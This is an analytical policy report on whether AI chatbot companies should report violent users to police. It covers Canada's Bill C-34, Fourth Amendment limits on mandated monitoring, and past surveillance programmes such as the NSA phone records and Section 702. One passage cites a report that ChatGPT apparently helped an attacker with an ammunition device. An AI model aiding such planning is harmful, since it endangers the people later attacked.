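The allegation about the reviewers matters most for policy. If it is true, OpenAI's staff recognised the danger and the failure came from whoever overruled them, so better detection would not have helped. If it is false, the reviewers may have judged the evidence insufficient, which would suggest that the threshold was too high or the case was ambiguous. O'Leary's letter describes the review but does not mention any recommendation.

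It is harder to establish whether a call would have saved anyone. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the attacker. Officers had visited her home several times over her mental health, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what the police knew, or it might have persuaded an officer to keep the guns.

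### The privacy commissioner's order

British Columbia's privacy regulator has also asked OpenAI for information on the company's policies and on ChatGPT's interactions with the attacker, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OpenAI did not comply. The regulator opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, the regulator announced on 27 October (OIPC's *Newsroom*).

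The investigation is about how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers, and whether that use is appropriate given that the answers might influence what people do. It does not concern OpenAI's failure to call the police.

In California, OpenAI also cited the province's privacy law as a reason to keep the conversations sealed. Judge Corley rejected this as a "vague reference" and noted that the province opposed sealing. OpenAI can argue without contradiction that the regulator asked for too much and that the public should not read the conversations. But this history shows how hard it can be for a government to see a company's records, even after eight deaths and with legal powers to demand documents.

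### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's federal government introduced an online safety bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026, four months after the attack. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and chatbots. It would cover public chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, if they have enough users or the government considers them a significant risk. ChatGPT would probably qualify, but a programming interface that a hacker uses to write malicious software might not.

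Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available. The section does not require the company to tell the police, or even to have an employee read the conversation.

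This could help someone in distress who is still willing to talk. It would do little about a user who calls a plan fictional, since that user has not openly expressed an intention. It also requires software that can recognise such statements, so in practice the company must scan conversations. Under section 12, the bill does not require companies to search proactively for "harmful content", which covers seven listed categories, such as incitement to violence. The two sections are compatible, but a user who read only section 12 could think chatbot conversations would be more private than they would be.

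Section 58 requires each company to publish a digital safety plan. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", by which the company decides whether to tell the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The plan must also give the number of such reports and the agencies that received them. Only the regulator, not the public, would learn the circumstances of the reports.

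Section 17 is the closest the bill comes to a reporting rule. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury. That standard is lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, because the risk need not be imminent. The Commission could narrow it by specifying when companies should notify the RCMP.

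As drafted, the bill does not require a chatbot company to report a user for threatening violence. The word "should" makes the guideline advisory, and breaking a guideline is not on the bill's list of violations. (A separate Canadian law already requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material.) But section 52 lets the government write regulations on how companies must deal with users who express violent intentions, and the government might try to use that power to create a reporting duty without going back to Parliament.

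The Commission could fine a company that breaks the act up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A court could fine a company up to $20 million or 5% for defying one of the Commission's orders. A company could therefore be fined heavily for hiding its criteria for calling the police, but not simply for deciding not to call them.

This avoids the incentive that leads banks to file weak reports, but lawsuits could bring it back. If courts award damages against OpenAI for not reporting a user, other companies will have good reason to report anyone who might later hurt somebody. A court might also treat the Commission's guidelines as a measure of reasonable care, which would give them more force than the bill does.

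The bill also does little to preserve evidence. Social media companies must keep violent or terrorist content and related data for a year after taking the content down, so that the police can request it. Chatbot companies have no such duty, although a banned user's conversations may be the best evidence of a plan.

Bill C-34 is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that on 5 December the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and will consider amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister will largely decide which amendments pass. The main disputes have been over a minimum age for social media accounts and the definition of hateful content, not police reports.

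### For and against compulsory reporting

Supporters of a legal duty object to leaving reporting decisions to a company that profits from its users' trust. OpenAI set its own threshold, changed it privately and could change it again. Another company might keep a stricter threshold, so whether the police heard about a threat would depend on which chatbot the person used. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, saw "systemic issues" in how OpenAI judged whether a threat was credible and imminent, according to The Logic.

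Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes a strict duty to report. Canada already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious payments. Diab argues that chatbot companies are less able than doctors or banks to judge what they see, because they would have to predict violence from what someone types. Health professionals find this difficult even when they know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. A chatbot company usually knows none of these, and it receives huge amounts of violent text from novelists, gamers and people who are simply angry.

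Diab therefore expects companies to protect themselves by reporting too much. The police, who already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, would have to investigate each person to learn whether the threat was real. People might also stop using chatbots to think through painful feelings if they believed any remark could lead to a police report.

The objection about over-reporting is strong, since serious threats are rare and even accurate software would flag many harmless people. The argument that companies lack context is less convincing in the Tumbler Ridge case. The police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, while OpenAI knew what the attacker had written, and a report would have been the easiest way to combine what they knew. A company's lack of context may be a reason to let somebody else make the final judgement.

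An independent triage agency, staffed by trained threat assessors, could receive companies' reports and pass only the serious ones to the police. Canada's financial intelligence agency does something similar with reports from banks.

Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting and make it clearer who is accountable. But he argues that it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations, and would judge fragments of text without knowing the person's circumstances.

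The first part of this reply applies less to a duty to report only what companies already know. OpenAI was scanning conversations in June 2025, though no law required it. Such a duty might even lead some companies to scan less so that they would have less to report. The second part depends on the agency's powers. If it could check whether someone owned a gun or had made earlier threats, it would know much more than OpenAI. It would also hold intimate conversations, mostly from people who had done nothing wrong, alongside police records. A government could reduce that danger by making the agency delete dismissed cases quickly and barring it from using the conversations for anything else.

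Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies, governments, the police and mental-health experts develop together. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI voluntarily promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. But Solomon complained that the promises came without "a detailed plan", Global News reported. He and OpenAI also gave different accounts of whether the company would re-examine old cases. A voluntary agreement needs at least a published text, so that people can tell whether the company has kept it.

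### Publishing the rules, or changing the product

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that companies should first disclose their standards for calling the police and publish yearly totals of what they pass to governments. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. He thinks critics should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, not by what everyone learned after the attack.

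Geist also warns that a low threshold for chatbots would presumably spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, since companies handle nearly everything people write. Bill C-34 partly avoids this by exempting private messages on social media. It is a little odd that the same violent sentence would fall under the bill if someone wrote it to a chatbot but not if they sent it to a friend.

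The bill's section 58 comes close to what Geist proposed. Its main weakness is that it would count reports without showing their results. If a company reported 500 users, readers could not tell whether the police had prevented attacks or visited harmless users, such as novelists. To fill that gap, the police would also have to publish how many reports they investigated, how many they dismissed and how many led to help or an arrest.

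Others, including the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, would focus on product design. Section 53 of the bill takes this approach by requiring companies to reduce the risk that a chatbot will encourage violence, pose as a licensed professional, or use manipulation to build emotional attachment.

If Mother Jones is right about the ammunition device, a better-designed ChatGPT would have refused to help and might have tried to calm the attacker down. Neither response involves reporting anyone, so there is no risk of sending the police to an innocent person's door. These responses might not have stopped the attack, because she could have planned it without ChatGPT. Design rules and reporting rules can also work together, since a refusal limits the help a dangerous person gets and a report addresses the danger that remains.

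### Rules elsewhere, and missing numbers

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty also covers crimes that have not happened yet but are likely to. The act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. It is debatable whether a chatbot is a hosting service, because the act was written for companies that store material on a user's behalf.

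British Columbia wants Canada to go beyond Bill C-34. In September, its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Criminal liability would give companies a stronger reason to report users than a published guideline would, but it would also encourage them to report too much.

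The effect of any of these rules is hard to predict without knowing how often companies now report users to the police. OpenAI publishes the number of child abuse reports it makes. In the letter, O'Leary promised to work on transparency about police referrals but gave no figure for referrals over threats of violence. Before requiring companies to report users, a government could ask each company for three numbers: how many users its reviewers considered for referral in a year, how many it referred, and how many more it would have referred under the proposed threshold. The police could use the last number to estimate their extra work before the law took effect.

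## Constitutional limits on monitoring that governments require

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by governments, not companies, so OpenAI's staff can read a flagged conversation without raising a constitutional question. If a law ordered OpenAI to read the same conversation, that might count as a government search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about phone booths, banks, email and location data.

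### From a phone booth to a phone's location

In 1965 FBI agents without a warrant attached a listening device to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth and recorded Charles Katz placing illegal bets. Under older cases, whether officers had conducted a search depended mainly on whether they physically intruded on someone's property, and the agents never entered the booth. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that they had conducted a search. Under the test that grew out of the case, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable. They then usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The warrant must specify what officers may search.

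*Katz* left open what happens when people give their information to somebody else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still used subpoenas, which don't require probable cause, to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had taken the risk that a bank would pass on what he showed it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police investigating a robber's threatening calls to his victim had the phone company record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court held that the suspect had voluntarily given those numbers to the company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Read broadly, it would leave every prompt unprotected, since nobody can use ChatGPT without sending text to OpenAI.

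Miller's banks had kept copies of his cheques because the Bank Secrecy Act required it. The Court had upheld that duty in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), after bankers and depositors challenged it. De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the act survive: officials still needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. Two of the justices who voted to uphold the act warned that significantly extending its reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

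A federal appeals court first refused to follow the bank cases in a case about email, *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that he kept a reasonable expectation of privacy in their contents even though the provider stored them. It also held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent it let officials get such contents without a warrant. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states.

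The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of shop robberies had required a suspect's phone company to reveal which cell towers his phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police trace the past movements of people nobody suspected at the time. It also found that people don't really choose to share these records, because modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

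On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant for Google's location records on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

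The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. The majority rejected both arguments. It saw no basis for exempting short periods from constitutional protection, and pointed out that nearly everything people do on a phone requires some kind of opt-in. It left the validity of the warrant to a lower court.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the third-party doctrine should apply because the search was short, centred on a public place and used data that Chatrie had opted to share. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but would have reached it through property law. Chatrie could edit, export and delete the records, so in Gorsuch's view they were his "effects", which the Fourth Amendment explicitly protects.

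The majority also compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, base their argument for protecting chat logs on that comparison. They concede that *Chatrie* concerned only location data, so they rely on *Warshak* to argue that the contents of what people write are also protected.

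Some judges have taken the opposite view of similar material. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon notes. In February 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan, Jed Rakoff, found that a defendant could not expect his conversations with Claude to stay confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy warned that it might disclose them, according to Paul, Weiss. But Rakoff was ruling on lawyer-client privilege, and both decisions came before *Chatrie*. The argument for requiring a warrant now looks stronger. A prompt is at least as personal as an email, and because few people read privacy policies, such a warning is weak evidence that users chose to share their thoughts with the police.

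### When a company searches for the state

Even if reading someone's prompts counts as a search, the Fourth Amendment applies only when the state is responsible for it. Under the private search doctrine, a company that looks on its own initiative does not violate the amendment, and the police may then examine what it found. For example, if a courier's staff open a damaged parcel, find white powder and call the police, they can look at the powder without a warrant.

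The doctrine does not apply if the company is acting as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Supreme Court attributed even the optional tests to the government, because regulators had removed legal barriers to them and wanted access to the results.

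A government can cause a company's search to count as a government search without ordering it. The Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal might have done this, because it would have exempted companies from identity checks if they ran an approved monitoring programme. A defendant caught by such a programme could have argued that the company was searching on the government's behalf.

In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had searched a man's accounts and reported him for child sexual exploitation. He argued that the companies had acted for the government, since federal law requires them to report such material. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto) and that the companies could have chosen not to search.

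Police who receive a report may repeat the company's search without a warrant but not extend it. In 2021 the same appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. AI companies rely on classifiers to find suspicious conversations. If a company forwards a flagged chat that no employee has read, police may need a warrant to read it, depending on the court. Human review before a report would reduce that problem, but it would also let more company staff read private conversations.

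### Four invented statutes

If Congress required AI companies to verify every user's name and keep it for five years, and officials needed a subpoena to see it, the law would probably survive because it closely resembles the bank rules in *Shultz*. The subpoena requirement would be important because in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, without giving hotels a chance to have a neutral official review their objections first. The Court did not object to the registers themselves.

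Opponents would probably challenge the identity law mainly under the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech. Someone who must show a passport before asking about a union or an abortion may decide not to ask. The government could cite a 2025 ruling that let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites. But the Texas law was meant to protect children and barred the sites from keeping identifying information, whereas the identity law would require companies to keep it.

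The outcome is much less certain for a law that required companies to keep all conversations for a year and release them only under a warrant. FRB Law's *The Surveillance State* argues that forcing a company to keep chats its users want to delete is itself a seizure. The government could cite another part of *Rosenow*, which held that police requests to preserve a suspect's account were not an unreasonable seizure because he could still use the account and the police needed further legal process to read anything. However, this law would apply to every user rather than to one suspect.

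Opponents could also cite *Chatrie*, in which the government defended its request as small and the majority answered that picking a few hours from an all-encompassing database did little to limit the intrusion. They could raise the same objection to a law that created such a database of people's thoughts. A court might still uphold the law if the retention period were short and the warrant rule strict, but would very likely strike it down without the warrant rule.

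Under *Rosenow*, a law requiring companies to report threats they already know about would probably be upheld. But if the law fined companies for not reporting threats they *should* have known about, they would have to search to avoid a fine, and a court could treat the duty to report as a duty to search.

A defendant could also argue that the child-abuse cases don't apply, because an abuse image is illegal in itself and an angry message usually isn't. *Chatrie* treated the government's demand for Google's data as a search, and a standing demand for all threatening conversations looks similar. The best answer is that an employee has already read the threat, so the police learn only what the company found for itself. That answer would not cover a year of older messages that the company attached to its report without reading.

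The fourth law would make companies scan everything for signs of serious crime and send the results to the police. It would probably be unconstitutional because the companies would be searching on the state's orders, almost always without grounds to suspect the person searched.

The government's best defence would be the "special needs" exception, under which courts allow some searches without suspicion if their main purpose is something other than ordinary crime-fighting. The Supreme Court used it to uphold drug and alcohol tests of railway workers, and lower courts have approved airport screening on similar grounds. But in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply the exception to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. Scanning everyone's chats for the police looks more like the hospital's testing than like the railway tests or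 airport screening.

Scanning only the people who apply for a restricted biology model would be easier to defend. Like airline passengers, they would know about the check and could decline it. They could still use the ordinary model.

### Would safeguards solve the problem?

De Mello Barreto thinks blanket monitoring may be constitutionally suspect and suggests rules that might make a narrower scheme constitutional. The law would limit scanning to signs of catastrophic misuse, set fixed dates for deleting data, and require an independent board. It would also bar police from using the data for any purpose except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of another crime. People could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

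A scan can be a search even if it looks for only a few things. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the quality or quantity of information officials obtain. No classifier is nearly as selective as a drug dog's sniff of a suitcase, though supporters might compare the two. The Court does not count the sniff as a search because it reveals only whether the suitcase contains illegal drugs. A classifier that looks for biological weapons flags text about viruses, and most people who write about viruses are doing nothing illegal.

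The bar on other uses would probably help most in court, because it would make the scheme less like the hospital case and more like airport screening. It would be hard to apply, though, because stopping a planned attack usually means arresting the attacker, and prosecutors would then want the transcript as evidence. The law would need a rule on whether they could have it.

Deletion dates would limit how far back officials could look, which was one of the Court's main worries in *Carpenter*, but they would not restrict scanning each message as it arrives.

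A board that reviews the system afterwards is a weaker check than a judge who must approve a search beforehand. The police in *Chatrie* first asked for more data and account details on all 19 users. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that they narrowed the request only because Google insisted. A better rule would require a judge's approval before officials could read a flagged conversation or learn whose it was, except in an emergency.

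The right to sue would fill a gap in how courts enforce the Fourth Amendment. Courts normally exclude illegally obtained evidence, but they make an exception when police relied on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects that, because of this exception, Chatrie will not benefit from winning his case. Excluding evidence also does nothing for an innocent user who is never prosecuted. Such a user could sue under de Mello Barreto's proposal, but only after learning of the search, so the law would also need to require notice.

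These safeguards, combined with a judge's approval, might be enough to make monitoring a restricted tier constitutional. They would probably not be enough for a scan of every user, which would still search millions of people without suspicion. De Mello Barreto accepts that courts may not require so many safeguards, but argues that clear rules would also improve on the present system, in which companies may hand over too much information because they are unsure what the law allows.

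### How authorities get conversations now

The simplest source of a suspect's chatbot messages is the suspect's own phone. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave police the passcode and consented to a search. Police found messages asking ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

The first known federal warrant to OpenAI, from September 2025, came from a child-abuse case in which investigators knew the suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the user who had sent that prompt and hand over identifying details. The Congressional Research Service calls this a reverse warrant because it started from a prompt and worked back to a person. Suarez and Mieczkowski class it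 as targeted. Both descriptions have some merit, since the police wanted one particular person but OpenAI had to search other people's chats to find that person. A warrant for everyone who had asked about a certain poison would be far more vulnerable to challenge.

Users' protection also depends on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, because the act generally requires officials to get a warrant for recent messages. Stanford CIS (2026) notes that the agent who sought the Sherlock Holmes warrant relied on the act, and Perkins Coie describes a panel that thought the act likely covers many chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, users depend on the constitutional argument, which is still unsettled. OpenAI's policy since January 2026 is to give governments user data only under valid legal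 process or in an emergency, but the company could change it.

Private lawsuits have reached far more conversations than any known warrant. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request that OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs, as she recounts in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.* (2025). In May she ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The court later scaled the order back, but the data OpenAI had already saved remained available for use in the lawsuit.

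Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs, with identifying details removed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to Jones Walker. The Supreme Court said something very similar about Miller's cheques. But in June a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for one person's ChatGPT records because they were preparation for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

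Companies publish how often governments ask for data. "Content" here means prompts and answers, and "account details" means information such as names and email addresses.

| Company and period | Content requests | Account-detail requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
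| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content grew elevenfold in 18 months, though its user base also grew. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of 10 emergency requests. These figures provide little information about national security demands, which Anthropic reports only as a range (0 to 99 for 2024).

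Content requests to OpenAI are far fewer than the reports it sends on its own initiative or because the law requires them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the American child-protection centre NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 870 for every content request. Rules about reporting therefore affect many more users than rules about warrants do.

### Canada and Europe

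The Fourth Amendment may not protect foreigners abroad at all. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not cover a search of a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico. An American law that required companies to monitor only foreign users would be harder to challenge in American courts, although lawyers could argue that the amendment still protects data stored in the United States.

Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms also protects reasonable expectations of privacy against the state. A law that authorises a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude no more than reasonably necessary, according to the government's Charter Statement on Bill C-34, which the justice minister tabled in the House of Commons in October 2026. Under section 1, the government can also defend a limit on Charter rights by showing that it is justified in a free and democratic society.

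Canadian courts have not adopted the American third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2014 that police need legal authority to learn the name behind an internet address, and in 2024 that the address itself deserves protection. The identity law might also survive a challenge in Canada, but police would probably need a judge's permission to use the records.

In Europe, a law that interferes with private life must have a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Both the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's charter impose versions of this test. Storing personal data counts as an interference even if no official looks at it. A law requiring companies to keep all conversations would therefore have to pass the test, and a court would not first have to decide whether storage is a seizure. The EU's highest court has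 struck down a law that made telecom companies keep records on everyone.

A proportionality test depends heavily on evidence about results. A European government defending the scan-everything law would have to explain how many misusers it would catch, how many harmless people it would flag, and why scanning only a restricted tier would not be enough. That test may be the only constitutional protection available to the man in Lyon who asked about viruses. It would bind the French government, but not an American government that ordered his chatbot's provider to scan his messages.

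## What states learned from earlier communications surveillance

There is hardly any evidence yet of what a law to monitor AI users would achieve. But governments have for years logged phone calls, collected emails and let companies scan messages, and independent reviewers have examined the results in several cases.

### American phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the phone records of most Americans. At first it relied on the president's authority. From May 2006 it used orders issued under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications in secret. The public found out in June 2013, when The Guardian published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

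The phone records listed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst could start a search only from a number that a designated official reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The search could return that number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million people.

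The government justified collecting phone records by saying it would quickly reveal terrorists' associates inside the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) tested that claim. The board is an independent federal agency, and its members could read classified files. Intelligence agencies had listed 12 cases in which the phone records contributed to a success, and the board sorted them by the role the records had played. Some cases fell into more than one category.

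| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Gave the FBI quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
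| Helped directly to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one suspect counted as unknown was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab but was not planning an attack. He was not entirely unknown, because the FBI had investigated him years earlier and his number was already linked to other open investigations. The NSA had started from a Somali number it was tracking, so the board doubted that the agency had needed everyone else's records to find him.

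Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring the emails of an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask him about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he abandoned the plan after learning he was under surveillance. The phone records contributed one previously unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

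The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. The phone records, like banks' suspicious activity reports, were mainly useful for learning more about people already under investigation.

Two of the board's five members dissented. Rachel Brand warned that the public would blame the intelligence agencies if they failed to prevent another attack. Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed with the board's assessment of the programme's results and wanted the programme modified rather than closed, according to Rappler.

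Supporters could also defend the programme as insurance against a rare disaster, and seven years without a success would not prove them wrong. If it stopped one attack every 20 years on average, there would still be a 70% chance that it would stop none in seven years (e^(−7/20) ≈ 0.70). But people could defend almost any programme that had never worked in the same way. The argument would be more convincing if some of the 12 cases, which the agencies chose themselves, had been near misses that only this database could have caught.

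The NSA also broke the rules for using the records. Until early 2009, its software compared each day's incoming records with a list that included thousands of numbers nobody had approved. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the database without realising it. The NSA's director told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA's reading of the court's orders "strains credulity". For the next six months the agency needed the court's approval for each number it searched, but he let the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital to national security. The board found no significant intentional misuse and blamed the system's complexity and vast scale. The finding is somewhat reassuring about the staff, but the court had still approved the programme for more than two years on the basis of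 an inaccurate description.

The board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in May 2015, and Congress changed the law in June. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of a court-approved number. Even so, 40 targets yielded more than 500 million records in 2017, including duplicates.

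In 2018 the NSA deleted everything the narrower programme had collected under the new law because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal power expired in March 2020. The board reported that year that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI didn't already have.

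### The messages of foreigners abroad

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It let American agencies collect the contents of emails, calls and other messages, as long as the targets were foreigners outside the United States. According to Michigan Public (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of targets each year.

Once a year, the surveillance court approved rules for choosing targets, handling their messages and searching what had been collected, so the government did not need a court order for each target. The government could then order communications companies to help. Defense One (2026) gives foreign hackers who attack American infrastructure as an example of a threat that an annual approval might cover.

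The oversight board's second report, in July 2014, was much more favourable than its first. It found that Section 702 had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases. One was the subway plot, where the NSA had used Section 702 to collect Zazi's emails to the courier. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on Section 702 data.

The government now says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure shows how heavily officials use the programme, but it doesn't show how much of that intelligence they could have got without it. The board's 30 cases are better evidence because each involved people or plots the agencies had not known about.

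The main abuse involved Americans. The agencies also collect the messages of people in the United States who correspond with foreign targets, and the FBI could search those messages by an American's name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 recorded about 278,000 improper searches, including searches for crime victims, people arrested at racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

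The FBI then tightened its procedures, for example by requiring staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which had been included by default. Its searches for Americans fell from roughly three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because more than half of the 2021 searches came from a single investigation into foreign hacking. Still, a few changes to software and approvals seem to have prevented many needless searches.

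In 2023, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended requiring a judge's approval for searches for Americans' messages in data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress renewed the law for two years in 2024 and added other reforms, but not that one. Opponents of a warrant rule argue that it would slow down intelligence work, according to Defense One.

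Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on another renewal. Surveillance continued because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The FISA court approved the latest set on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

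The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose any renewal this year without major reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Wyden said real reform had never felt so close.

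This dispute may also affect users of AI models. If an AI company counts as a communications company under the law, officials could use existing orders to obtain a foreign user's chats, provided the user fits one of the approved purposes. That might not be difficult to show for a man in Lyon who has asked hundreds of questions about viruses, but somebody would have to suspect him first.

### Europe's Data Retention Directive

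In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union required phone and internet companies to keep records on all their customers for six months to two years. The records covered who had contacted whom, when, and where a mobile phone had been, but not the contents of messages. Each country decided when its police could see the records. The official aim was to help investigate serious crime.

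The European Commission's 2011 evaluation of the Data Retention Directive found that police were making more than two million requests for data a year. The Commission judged the data valuable, but many governments could not supply good figures on what it had achieved. About 90% of the records police requested were no more than six months old, so the longer retention periods added little.

Germany's constitutional court struck down the national data retention law in 2010, which allowed a rough test of whether the law had helped police solve crimes. In a study for the justice ministry, the Max Planck Institute for criminal law found no sign that police solved fewer crimes afterward. However, general crime statistics could easily miss an effect on a few serious cases, which were the reason for the law.

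The main harm of the EU's Data Retention Directive was to the privacy of people whom nobody suspected. In April 2014 the EU's highest court annulled the directive because it covered everyone, including people with no link to crime and professionals bound by confidentiality. The directive also didn't require a judge or independent body to approve access to the data.

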